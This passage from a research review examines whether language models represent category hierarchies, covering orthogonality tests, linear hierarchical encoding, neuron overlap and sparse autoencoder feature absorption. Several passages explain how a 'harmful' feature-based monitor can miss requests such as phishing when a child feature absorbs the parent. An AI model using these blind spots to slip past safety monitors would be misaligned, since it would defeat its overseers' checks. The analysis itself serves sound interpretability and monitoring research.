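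The more informative control keeps the word lists and shuffles the output vectors among the tokens. With complete lists, the cosines stayed close to 0 after shuffling, as expected from the blegg example. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that a child concept's sample included words missing from its parent's. The real vectors still gave cosines close to 0, while the shuffled ones gave about −0.2.

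A calculation with perpendicular tokens comes close to that figure. About 70% of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample. They have an average score of 1 on the parent's vector, and the other 30% score 0, so $p\cdot c = 0.7\lVert p\rVert^2$. If the parent has $r$ times as many words as the child, the cosine is

$$\frac{-0.3}{\sqrt{r-0.4}},$$

which is −0.24 for $r=2$ and −0.19 for $r=3$. The real model avoids this drop because words missing from the parent's sample still score close to 1 on its vector.

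For average vectors, the right angle and the membership score measure the same thing, because $p\cdot(c-p)=0$ holds exactly when the child's sampled words have an average score of 1 on the parent's vector. Park and colleagues' estimator is not a plain average, but they treat the two as similar when they explain the shuffled result. With separate samples, the orthogonality test is therefore close to a weaker version of the held-out test, since most of the child's words were also used to estimate the parent. Samples with no words in common would give a clearer contrast. For a parent with twice as many words as its child, the shuffled cosine would be about −0.58, while a real category should still give about 0.

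The similarity between siblings is better additional evidence. In Gemma, vectors for concepts that are close in WordNet, such as "mammal" and "bird", have clearly positive cosines. After shuffling, siblings are nearly perpendicular, while parents and children remain similar because they share words. The theory allows siblings to be unrelated: lants and nants both contain the blegg vector, but their own vectors, $a$ and $b$, are perpendicular. Park and colleagues nevertheless present the siblings' similarity as a prediction of their theory, because both vectors contain the animal vector. Since the theory doesn't require it, the similarity in Gemma comes from what the model learned about the words. It shows that two concepts belong together, but doesn't identify the broader concept they both fall under.

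Other patterns that look hierarchical need the same shuffled control. The average of a few perpendicular token vectors is longer than the average of many, so narrower concepts have longer vectors even in an invented hierarchy. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* reports that the steps from a parent to two of its children point partly away from each other, with an average cosine of about −0.30 in models of images and of text. Averaging alone can produce a similar value. The steps from blegg to lant and from blegg to nant have a cosine of −0.5, and in general, when a parent is the average of $k$ perpendicular children of equal length, the cosine is $-1/(k-1)$, or −0.33 for four children.

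### How word co-occurrence produces the geometry

Even a pattern that survives shuffling may come from word co-occurrence and not from a mechanism for representing "is a kind of". The derivation by Nava and Wyart starts from a score for each pair of words $i$ and $j$,

$$M_{ij} = \frac{2\,(P_{ij}-P_iP_j)}{P_{ij}+P_iP_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often the two occur together and $P_iP_j$ is how often they would do so by chance. The score is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that do so three times as often. It is never above 2. The score matters because of word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it. In a simplified form of word2vec, training makes the dot products between word vectors match these scores as closely as possible.

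Nava and Wyart counted how often nouns listed in WordNet appear within 16 positions of each other in the English Wikipedia. The average score fell steadily with the distance $d$ between two words in WordNet, roughly as $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. Each additional step in the tree reduces the score to about 29% of its previous value.

The derivation relies on the assumptions that the score depends only on distance and that the tree is perfectly regular. In one such tree, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Swapping "bird" and "fish" leaves the distances in the tree unchanged, and so does swapping the whole plant branch with the animal branch. These symmetries determine the eigenvectors of $M$, which are patterns of seven numbers, one per word, that multiplication by $M$ only rescales. Some eigenvectors assign the same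 number to all words on the same level. The others split a branch, with positive numbers on one side, negative numbers on the other and zeros outside the branch.

The eigenvalue of a pattern is the factor by which $M$ rescales it, and patterns with larger eigenvalues account for more of the variation among the word vectors. Nava and Wyart prove that the main split of a taller branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a shorter one. With their fitted formula, the eigenvalue is 2.71 for the split between plants and animals, and 1.80 for both the split between bird and fish and the split between flower and tree. The main axes of the word vectors therefore separate broad categories first and narrower ones later.

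The test compared the predicted axes with the actual ones in 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, using only nouns that are single tokens in Gemma. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors matched the prediction better than two kinds of shuffled vectors did. One shuffle reassigned vectors across the whole vocabulary. The other only rearranged the 15 vectors within each tree, which shows that the match depends on the words' positions and not just on which words are in the tree. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.

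Nava and Wyart then built artificial word vectors from the fitted formula and ran Park and colleagues' test on them, including the separate 70% samples. The step from parent to child was nearly perpendicular to the parent, while with random parents the cosines were well away from 0. Held-out words also scored higher on their category's vector than random words did, though their scores varied more than in Gemma. So both the near-right angle and the membership result can arise without any mechanism devoted to hierarchy.

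The artificial vectors come from WordNet distances and two fitted numbers, not from the counts for individual pairs of words. The experiment shows that vectors can pass the test whenever similarity falls with distance in the tree. In the Wikipedia counts, similarity does fall this way on average, but individual pairs vary. The derivation also covers only word2vec. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers a possible link to language models. It finds that training to predict the next word implicitly favours a similar matrix factorization, in which the model learns the concepts with the largest singular values fastest.

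This account also weakens the test as evidence of subsumption, because vectors built from distances alone pass it, and you can't tell from distances which word is the parent. That information comes from the word lists, because the researchers use WordNet to put every mammal word under "animal" before they estimate any vector.

The test also needs concepts that correspond to sets of single tokens. A list of words such as "scam" and "forgery" could show how a model arranges its vocabulary for fraud, but a request for a phishing email may contain none of those words. Its harmfulness depends on the whole request, not on the next token. For concepts defined by whole texts, the evidence so far is negative. When Gangloff applied Park and colleagues' estimator to texts about mathematical structures, using activations from inside the network, the parent vector was not orthogonal to the difference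 between the child and parent vectors, and the containment scores stayed at chance.

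## Reading and editing parent categories inside the network

Park and colleagues' test cannot handle names that take several tokens, such as "Lionel Messi", and it doesn't show how a model uses a category while it processes text. Researchers need the activations in the layers between input and output to study that. They can try to read an item's parent category from those activations, or change the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

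### Why reading a category is weak evidence

Suppose a probe is given a model's activation for "Tokyo" and correctly picks Japan from a list of countries. The activation has thousands of coordinates, and the probe can use any of them, including some that have no effect on the model's next word. If one coordinate determines the model's answer and another holds an unused copy of the same information, a probe trained on the copy will score perfectly, even though editing the copy won't change the model's answer.

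A probe can also read a parent category from a network that doesn't represent the hierarchy. Japanese cities appear in similar texts, so their activations may lie close together, and a probe can learn to label that cluster "Japan" from this similarity alone.

A probe that reads each level separately can produce an impossible chain of categories. When Sakata and colleagues read the ancestors of "dolphin" from Llama 3.1 8B, they got Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, and then "fish" one level up. For Leping, a city in China, they got India, then Eastern Asia, then Asia. The two higher answers are right for Leping, but India is not in Eastern Asia.

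### A map from child to parent

Sakata and colleagues' Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE) starts from the activations a model computes while identifying an item's parent category. The prompt contains five solved examples, then an item such as Tokyo and a list of possible parents, from which the model has to name the right one. Let $s$ be the activation at the item's last token in an earlier layer, and $o$ the average activation over the parent's tokens in a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the two layers are 12 and 21.

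The network's path from $s$ to $o$ is not linear, but a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, approximates it near any one example. The matrix records how much each number in $o$ changes when a number in $s$ changes slightly. Averaging over eight examples gives one linear map:

$$o \approx Ws + b.$$

Running the map backwards turns the parent's activation into a direction in the space where the child lies. The concept vector for Japan is

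$$v_{\text{Japan}} \propto \text{average of } W^{\dagger}(o-b) \text{ over items whose parent is Japan},$$

scaled to length 1. $W^{\dagger}$ is a low-rank inverse, which keeps only the directions that $W$ transmits most strongly, 160 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. A full inverse would magnify noise. If $W$ shrinks some direction to a thousandth of its length, the inverse stretches it a thousandfold, and an error of 0.01 in $o$ becomes an error of 10.

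To read an item's parent, the researchers take the dot product of its activation with every candidate's concept vector and choose the largest. To steer Paris from France to Germany, they change the activation $h$ at the last token of "Paris" in every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\lVert h\rVert\,(v_{\text{Germany}} - v_{\text{France}}).$$

With $\beta = 0.085$, the value for Llama 3.1 8B, the change is at most 17% of the activation's length. Steering succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France.

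The hierarchies cover places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics, and the models are Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. For each model, the researchers kept only the parent–child pairs that it already answered correctly. They also held out whole subtrees to test the map on unfamiliar branches. For places, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa, so a map learned from pairs like Paris and France had to work for Tokyo and Japan. However, building the vector for Japan still requires some correctly labelled Japanese places.

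### Comparisons and controls

LHE competed with two simpler methods. One used the average activation of a parent's children as its concept vector, so that the steering direction was close to a difference in means. The other was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained to separate one parent's children from the rest. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over the five domains:

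| Method | Parent read correctly | Steering succeeds | Other answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| SVM | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| LHE | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The last column comes from applying each edit to items that belong to neither the old parent nor the new one. LHE had substantial side effects, turning 21% of the model's previously correct answers about these items into wrong ones. The SVM had an advantage in this comparison because its training data included part of the test set.

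The poor result for averages fits Gangloff's finding that difference-in-means vectors miss information the network contains. But steering success also depends heavily on the prompt. When Sakata and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice question with plain sentences such as "Tokyo is part of", the mean success rate in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.16 to 0.55 for averages and from 0.56 to 0.80 for LHE.

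Random directions of the same length almost never worked, with a success rate of 0.0014 in Llama 3.1 8B and at most 0.014 in any model. This control shows that the edits do more than disturb the network.

Reading accuracy across the four models was 0.74 to 0.84 with the correct parent labels and under 0.02 with shuffled ones. This confirms that LHE usually picks the right parent and not just any parent at the right level, but it doesn't test for invented hierarchies, because the researchers built the map and the concept vectors from correct pairs and shuffled only the labels used for scoring. The shuffled labels gave every child a wrong parent, so a method that reads 75% of parents correctly could match at most 25% of them. If its errors were spread evenly over 30 wrong parents, they would match about 0.8% of the shuffled labels, and the measured figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.7%. A test for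 invented hierarchies needs to scramble the labels first, build the vectors from them, and then measure how well LHE does.

### Parents that can be read but not changed

In Qwen3 14B, LHE read the parent correctly for 80% of organisms but steered only 12% of them. In Llama 3.2 3B, it read 90% correctly and steered 65%. For people, it read 85% correctly and steered 25% in Qwen3 14B. All four models answered these items correctly, so differences in what the models know about them don't explain the gap.

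Sakata and colleagues interpret this as a difference between what a model encodes and what it uses. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, editing only layers 1 to 10 gave a steering success of 0.40, while editing only layers 12 to 21 gave 0.04. The researchers could still read the parent at layer 12, but by then the network may already have passed it on to later parts of the text, in which case editing the original would have little effect on the answer.

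But an edit may fail even when the model uses the category, either because the model uses directions that the linear map misses or because the edit works with one prompt and not another. With plain sentences, even the averages steered organisms in Qwen3 14B 54% of the time, compared with 15% under multiple choice. The low score for organisms therefore reflects the multiple-choice format at least as much as the model.

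Further training to follow users' requests can also widen the gap. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76 on reading and 0.50 on steering, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.71 and 0.43 on the same items. Most deployed models are instruction-tuned, so results on base models probably overstate how well these edits would work in practice.

### Moving to a new domain

When the researchers fitted the map on one domain and tested it on another, reading accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but steering success dropped sharply, in some cases to almost nothing. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single map for all domains and levels read 66% of parents correctly and had a steering success of 0.36, compared with 75% and 0.56 for separate maps.

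Even if a probe reads a new kind of concept accurately, an edit based on that probe may not work. For example, a harm probe might recognize a new category of request, but editing along the probe's direction might not suppress it.

Sakata and colleagues argue that the domains nevertheless share an internal shape. They treated each domain's concept vectors as a cloud of points and used persistent homology, which expands a ball around every point and records when groups merge and loops form. The average distance between two domains on this measure was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and a baseline, such as nouns from film reviews. The comparison is uneven because the noun clouds were activations taken directly from the network, while the domain vectors were averages that had passed through the inverse map and had length 1. That processing could make any five sets of vectors look alike,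 whether or not they form hierarchies. Sending an invented hierarchy through the same steps would show whether it does.

### Editing a parent and asking about its ancestors

The study's strongest test is for ancestor consistency. In one case, the researchers edited the network's representation of Mampong, a town in Ghana, using the vector for the Philippines minus the vector for Ghana. They then asked for the town's country, region and continent in three separate prompts, each with solved examples at the matching level. The answers should change from Ghana to the Philippines, from Western Africa to Southeast Asia, and from Africa to Asia.

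A change counts as successful if the new label scores higher than the old one. An ancestor that the old and new parents share counts as kept if it is still the top answer among all the options. For places in Llama 3.1 8B, the success rates were:

| Levels the edit should change | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.42 changed | 0.85 kept | 0.85 kept |
| Country and region | 0.32 changed | 0.55 changed | 0.85 kept |
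| All three | 0.30 changed | 0.56 changed | 0.63 changed |

The bottom row is odd because the continent changed about twice as often as the country. If the model derived the continent from the edited country, the continent should change no more often than the country does. In at least 33% of cases, Asia outranked Africa while Ghana still outranked the Philippines. All three levels changed together for at most 30% of places. Sakata and colleagues say that their results don't establish step-by-step propagation through the ancestors, and these figures support that caution.

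The number of options can't explain the pattern, since the score compares only two labels at each level. A likelier explanation is that the edit already contains the change of continent. The vectors for African countries cluster together, as do those for Asian countries, so subtracting Ghana and adding the Philippines also subtracts what African countries share and adds what Asian countries share. Suppose the log-odds are 2 for Africa over Asia and 6 for Ghana over the Philippines, and the edit lowers both by 4. Asia then scores higher than Africa, but the Philippines still scores lower than Ghana. This account also explains why the edit preserves shared ancestors, since the part common to two countries in the same region cancels.

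On this account the vectors nest, much as in Park and colleagues' geometry, where a child's vector contains its parent's. But the experiment would not show that the model infers an ancestor from a parent. To check whether it does, researchers could remove the part that all Asian countries share from the vector for the Philippines, and the part that all African countries share from the vector for Ghana. If the model's answer about the continent still changed, the model would be inferring the continent from the country.

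The mismatch is larger in other domains. This table gives the success rates for edits meant to change exactly two levels:

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B: parent | Llama 3.1 8B: grandparent | Qwen3 14B: parent | Qwen3 14B: grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Research topics | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| People | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Organizations | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
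| Organisms | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

After an edit to change a footballer from "soccer player" to "physicist", Llama 3.1 8B would typically rank "scientist" above "athlete" but still rank "soccer player" above "physicist", which violates entailment. Editing is close to consistent only for organisms in Llama 3.1 8B, and that result is based on 55 items, while the figures for people are based on 28 to 30.

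Without an edit, the new label won in almost none of the cases in most settings, and in at most 23% in any setting. The baseline for this two-label test is therefore well below 0.5, and even 0.30 is well above what the unedited model would give. But an edit that destroyed the model's preference for the old label without creating one for the new label should give a rate of 0.5, so 0.56 and 0.63 are less impressive than they look.

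Some of the evidence suggests that the edits did not merely destroy information. In 86% of the cases where Llama 3.1 8B failed to make a required change, its top answer was the same as before the edit, so most failed edits did too little. When only the direct parent was edited, the new parent ranked above the old one in about 36% of cases across all domains, and first among all the options in 31%. However, the researchers used random directions as a control only for direct parents. Repeating that control for regions and continents would give a proper baseline for the higher levels.

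The 0.85 figure for shared ancestors should also be compared with a baseline. The unedited models gave the right ancestor in 59 to 100% of cases, depending on the setting, and an edit that does nothing keeps every correct answer. The averaging method kept 86 to 87% of shared ancestors for places, slightly more than LHE, mainly because its edits rarely changed anything.

### Neurons shared by broad and narrow concepts

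Some researchers look for hierarchy in individual neurons. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, tested each neuron of Pythia 12B as a detector for one concept. A neuron counted as an expert on "dog" if its activation alone separated 400 sentences about dogs well enough from 1,000 about other concepts. The researchers published the method as *ExpertLens* in 2026.

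They chose ten broad concepts and four narrower ones for each. Of the expert neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also expert neurons for "animal". For the other broad concepts, the share ranged from 32% for "occupation" to 76% for "sport".

Two shuffled baselines show what to expect without a real hierarchy. Assigning each broad concept four random narrower ones gave 0.6 to 9%. Keeping the groups intact but giving them the wrong parent, such as "animal" for sock, shirt, jeans and jacket, gave 3 to 15%. The wrong-parent baseline is stricter because sock and shirt still share many neurons. The real groups scored far above it in every domain.

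The overlap shows that the model links "animal" with what the animals tested have in common, but it is weaker evidence that "dog" falls under "animal". If neurons worked like defining attributes, every expert neuron for "animal" should also be an expert on "dog". The published percentages instead measure how many of the neurons common to the child concepts are also neurons for the parent. These percentages need not reach 100%, because dog, cat, horse and cheetah are all mammals and so share features that "animal" should lack.

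The overlap between two concepts' neurons seems to reflect similarity more than subsumption. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that siblings such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle" shared more neurons with each other than either did with "vehicle". Across 1,000 pairs of words, overlap correlated at 0.79 with human similarity ratings, close to the 0.84 between people. The sentences may also contribute to the result, because a language model wrote them and a factual description of dogs is likely to include the word "animal". A neuron that detects that word could then qualify as an expert on dogs. Removing the parent's name from the children's sentences would rule this out. The researchers also did not activate the shared neurons to see what the model would write.

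The appendix of *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 2B's features for broader categories were nested within those for narrower ones, as expected. The features that mattered for naming an animal's class were generally among those that mattered for naming its order, and these were generally among those for its family. But Gemma made mistakes on the task and steering with these features worked poorly, so the researchers left the finding out of their main results.

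### Passing a property from category to member

Behavioural tests check for a hierarchy without looking inside the model. If a model that respects the hierarchy is told that birds have some property, it should infer that robins, as members of the category, have it too. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, used an invented property so that the models could not rely on memorized facts. They asked four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?"

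The 2,016 true pairs came with an equal number of false ones, half of them chosen because the two things were similar. A bee, for example, is closer to the researchers' vector for "bird" than a penguin is. The models answered 79 to 90% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They were also more likely to extend a property to similar things. The correlation between their tendency to say yes and a similarity measure based on human judgements was 0.59 to 0.68. People similarly extend a property of birds more readily to robins than to penguins.

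Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activations that carries the judgement "B is a kind of A". They trained a rotation of activation space to isolate a subspace, copied its contents from one question into another, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. With the similarity measure based on human judgements, this worked in 80 to 85% of cases, but only in 63 to 67% for dissimilar members and similar non-members, such as penguins and bees. The rotation did worse when they trained it to produce two arbitrary words instead of yes and no, so the method wasn't simply imposing answers on the network.

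The drop means that the subspace mixes category membership with similarity. Part of the drop probably reflects the models' own mistakes, since similarity accounts for many of their wrong answers. Either way, a developer who edited this subspace to change what belongs to a category would also change how the model treats things that merely resemble the category's members.

These tests treat "birds are daxable" as applying to all birds, although people accept such statements even when there are exceptions, as Hampton's students did with knives and kitchen utensils. *DERELAB* (2026) includes exceptions in its questions. A property passes from a category to everything below it unless a later statement blocks the property for a narrower group, and another statement can restore it for a group further down.

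### How training produces the grouping

A model can learn to extend properties from some members of a category to others without reading the category's name. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching, where entities on the same branch shared properties. They wrote training texts that used made-up words for all the names and properties and stated only which entity had which property. They mixed these texts into the continued training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

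They also gave one entity a new property and measured how likely the model was to assign it to that entity's sibling, which had never appeared with the property. The model was more likely to assign the sibling this new property than properties that belonged only to entities outside the sibling's lowest-level category. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training texts, the difference disappeared. Clustering the activations by cosine distance recovered the whole tree in OLMo 2 1B after the training but not before.

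The experiment shows how a tree can form from overlapping properties alone. But the inference is from one entity to its sibling, and one sibling having a property doesn't entail that the other has it. The tree also has no named parents, so nothing in it could serve as the broader concept in an entailment test. Finding such a tree in a safety model's activations would show that the model groups similar requests, but a developer would still have to test whether it applies "harmful" to all of them.

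Larger models generalized the new property less when the amount of data stayed the same. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that large models can memorize the individual facts quickly, which leaves less pressure to use the categories. Consistent with this, the larger Pythia models learned the facts faster but generalized more slowly. The grouping faded after the training texts stopped supporting it, and a prompt that implied different categories could override it.

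### Right about the child, wrong about the parent

Models that process images often name an object correctly but get its broader categories wrong. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) gave models four-option questions about photographs at every level of several taxonomies. Qwen2.5-VL-72B identified the species in 55.0% of plant photographs, but answered correctly at every level for only 32.8%. So when it got the species right, it also got all the broader categories right about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-4o.

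When Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly named a manufactured object from ImageNet, whose categories come from WordNet, it got all of the object's ancestor categories right only a quarter of the time. Some of the errors may be due to debatable parent categories in WordNet, but that hardly explains the errors on biological categories. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the exact rates are out of date.

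Tan and colleagues found that language models gave inconsistent answers even though the models' embeddings contained enough information to recover the hierarchy and arranged it at right angles, as in Park and colleagues' test. A model can therefore pass both a reading test and an orthogonality test without applying the parent category whenever it applies the child category.

Recent models still have trouble with a related case of subsumption. Breaking any rule in a rulebook breaks the rulebook, so "breaks this rule" falls under "breaks the rulebook". *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested six language models as judges on 500 scenarios, using OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each judge's verdict on the whole rulebook did not always agree with its verdicts on the individual rules. Telling the judges which rules take priority significantly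 reduced the inconsistency in three of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, but did not eliminate it.

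## Whether a child feature in a sparse autoencoder switches on its parent

Unlike the probes and concept vectors in the previous section, an SAE learns its features without labelled examples, so a developer who wants to detect harmful requests can search its dictionary for a feature that responds to them. Under activation implication, that feature covers phishing only if it is active whenever the narrower "phishing" feature is. But SAE training favours activating few features, and keeping a parent active alongside its child uses one more than necessary.

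### Why sparsity turns the parent off

Suppose a network represents a parent concept by a direction $p$, and adds a direction $c$ when a child concept applies too. Both directions have length 1, and they are perpendicular. The activation is $p$ for an input that belongs only to the parent, and $p+c$ for one that also belongs to the child. An SAE with two features, whose directions also have length 1, can encode these inputs in two ways:

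| | Faithful code | Absorbing code |
|---|---|---|
| Parent feature's direction | $p$ | $p$ |
| Child feature's direction | $c$ | $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Active on $p$ | Parent (1) | Parent (1) |
| Active on $p+c$ | Parent (1) and child (1) | Child (1.41) |

Both codes rebuild both inputs exactly. On $p+c$, the faithful code uses two features with a total activation of 2, while the absorbing code uses one feature with an activation of 1.41. Some SAEs penalise total activation, which favours the absorbing code. Top-K SAEs allow a fixed number of active features per input, so absorption lets another feature be active. Under either rule, activation implication fails for the absorbing code on every input that contains the child, because the parent feature detects "parent but not child". It can do this by using the direction $p-c$, which gives 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p+c$.

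An SAE can also slide into absorption gradually. If the child feature takes over a share $\delta$ of the parent's content, the parent feature has to supply only $1-\delta$, and the total activation on $p+c$ is

$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

Total activation falls steadily from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$, so every small increase in $\delta$ reduces a penalty on it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for features whose directions can change length.

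They also trained an SAE with four features on artificial activations built from four perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one change, letting one concept (the child) occur only with another (the parent). The parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present, while the features for the two unrelated concepts remained perfect.

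The network in these examples represents the hierarchy correctly. Every activation that contains $c$ also contains $p$, so a linear probe along $p$ would fire on both kinds of input. A parent feature that fails to activate is therefore weak evidence that the model itself lacks the hierarchy.

### How researchers discovered absorption

Chanin and colleagues found absorption while checking whether SAE features work as classifiers. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every word, and examined Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for the model. In one of these SAEs, a feature looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short". A different feature, which responded to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fired on that word.

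The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of an S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. The researchers then deleted the contribution of one feature at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the letter S fell. Deleting the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the part of that feature that lay along the S probe's direction, deleting the rest no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using the parent's content carried by the child feature.

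Researchers usually name a feature from the texts that activate it most. For the main feature, "short" never appears in those texts, so reading them could not have revealed this gap.

To measure absorption more widely, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that a linear probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main features fired. They counted a word as absorbed if deleting one feature had a much larger effect than deleting any other, and if that feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified words that were absorbed. It probably underestimates the problem, because it misses cases in which several features share the parent's content or the main feature fires weakly. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text.

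Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including some trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per input. Tuning these settings reduced absorption but did not remove it. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the accuracy of the linear probes.

An SAE can also divide a concept in a way that is easier to handle. One of the Gemma Scope SAEs had separate features for words starting with a capital L and a lower-case l, and a developer who knows about both can monitor both. With absorption, the cases where the parent feature stays off are hard to predict and may be spread over many narrow features. A monitor could classify a request as harmful whenever the "harmful" feature or any of its children is active, but the developer would then have to find all the children, which the parent feature was supposed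 to make unnecessary.

Switching off the "harmful" feature does nothing on a request where absorption already keeps it off, and switching off a "phishing" feature that has absorbed it also removes the model's information that the request is harmful.

### Parents that fire weakly

In the first artificial data, every concept had a strength of exactly 1 when present. Chanin and colleagues also let the strength of the parent concept vary, and the SAE then settled on something between the two codes:

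| Parent concept | Child concept | Parent feature | Child feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit a child feature whose direction contains about 0.78 units of the parent for every unit of the child, since $\sqrt{1+0.78^2}\approx 1.27$. The parent feature adds the rest of the parent, which is 0.22 in the second row and 0.12 in the third. In the last row the child feature supplies slightly more of the parent than the input contains, so the parent feature stays off.

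Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. If a test counts any positive activation, the implication holds in the second and third rows and fails in the fourth. A monitor that requires an activation of at least 0.5 would miss the parent concept in all three rows, even though it is strongly present in each.

Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. A weaker form appeared when the child concept occurred without the parent 5% of the time. Harm categories have such exceptions, so absorption probably affects them too.

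A Top-K SAE can also break activation implication without any absorption. Zhang and colleagues point out in their geometric study that a feature can have a positive score and still be inactive because other features score higher. If an SAE keeps only two features and the scores are 3 for phishing, 2 for email and 1 for fraud, the phishing feature is on but its parent, fraud, is off. Checking the scores before the cut would distinguish this from absorption, where the parent's score is low.

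### When one parent feature replaces its children

Sparsity can also have nearly the opposite effect, keeping the parent feature and removing its children. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Zhang and colleagues of the geometric study, derive the conditions under which this is a net benefit.

They assume that each child $i$ in a family has the direction $v + a r_i$. The parent direction $v$ is common to the whole family, $r_i$ is specific to the child, and $a$ is the residual scale, which says how much the children differ from one another. All the $v$ and $r_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular. If $k$ children are present at once, as in a text about apples, bananas and pears, the activation is

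$$x = kv + a\sum_{i} r_i,$$

where the sum runs over the $k$ children. The cost of a code is its squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature.

With one feature per child, the reconstruction is exact and the cost is $\lambda k$. With a single parent feature along $v$, the best reconstruction is $kv$. This loses the $k$ residuals, each with a squared length of $a^2$, so the cost is $a^2k + \lambda$. The parent feature is cheaper when

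$$a^2k + \lambda < \lambda k, \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda > \frac{a^2k}{k-1}.$$

For $k=3$ and $a=0.5$, the threshold is $0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$. At a penalty of 0.3, the loss is 0.90 with three child features and 1.05 with the parent feature. At a penalty of 0.5, the loss is 1.50 with the child features and 1.25 with the parent feature.

If only one child is present, using the parent feature gives a loss of $a^2+\lambda$ and using the child feature gives a loss of $\lambda$, so the parent feature never gives the lower loss. The result therefore matters most for concepts that often occur together and has little bearing on a request that belongs to only one kind of harm.

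Neither of these codes keeps a parent feature active beside its children. A code that does would use one feature for $v$ and one for each residual. It reconstructs the input exactly, so its loss is $\lambda(k+1)$, which is $\lambda$ more than using the child features alone. In this model, the code that satisfies activation implication therefore never has the lowest loss, whatever the penalty.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues use "absorption" for the collapse of child features into their parent, while Chanin and colleagues use it for child features that take over the parent's content. After a collapse, a "harmful" feature still works but the dictionary doesn't distinguish fraud from violence, whereas absorption in Chanin's sense leaves a working fraud feature and a "harmful" feature that misses some harmful cases. *HiPACE* describes Chanin's version as a child feature that skips some members of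 a concept, although in Chanin's experiments the parent feature skipped them. From here on, "absorption" has Chanin's meaning.

### Testing the threshold

On artificial data, the switch from child features to a parent feature occurred within 5.3% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings. But Zhang, Yuan and colleagues located the switch by comparing the losses of the same two codes that the prediction compares, so the agreement mostly confirms the algebra. The result also shows that the most common number of active children can stand in for the whole range. Training Top-K SAEs on such data was a better test, and the switch occurred within one sparsity level of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

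The researchers predicted that families with a higher threshold would collapse less, but this failed in the first test on a language model. They committed to the prediction before running the test, which used 50 WordNet families in a public SAE for Pythia 160M, a small language model. They measured collapse by using prompts about one child at a time and checking how often the same SAE feature was the strongest. The prediction required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between threshold and collapse, and the result was +0.41. A replication on a model with 410 million parameters gave +0.49.

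Family size explains much of the failure. In a family of $K$ children, any one feature has about a $1/K$ chance of being the strongest, so small families appear more collapsed. The researchers had also used $K$ instead of $k$ in the threshold, and $K/(K-1)$ is also higher for small families (1.33 for four children, 1.11 for ten). Once they subtracted the chance level, the correlation was close to zero. The test also matched the theory poorly, because the theory predicts no collapse when only one child is present.

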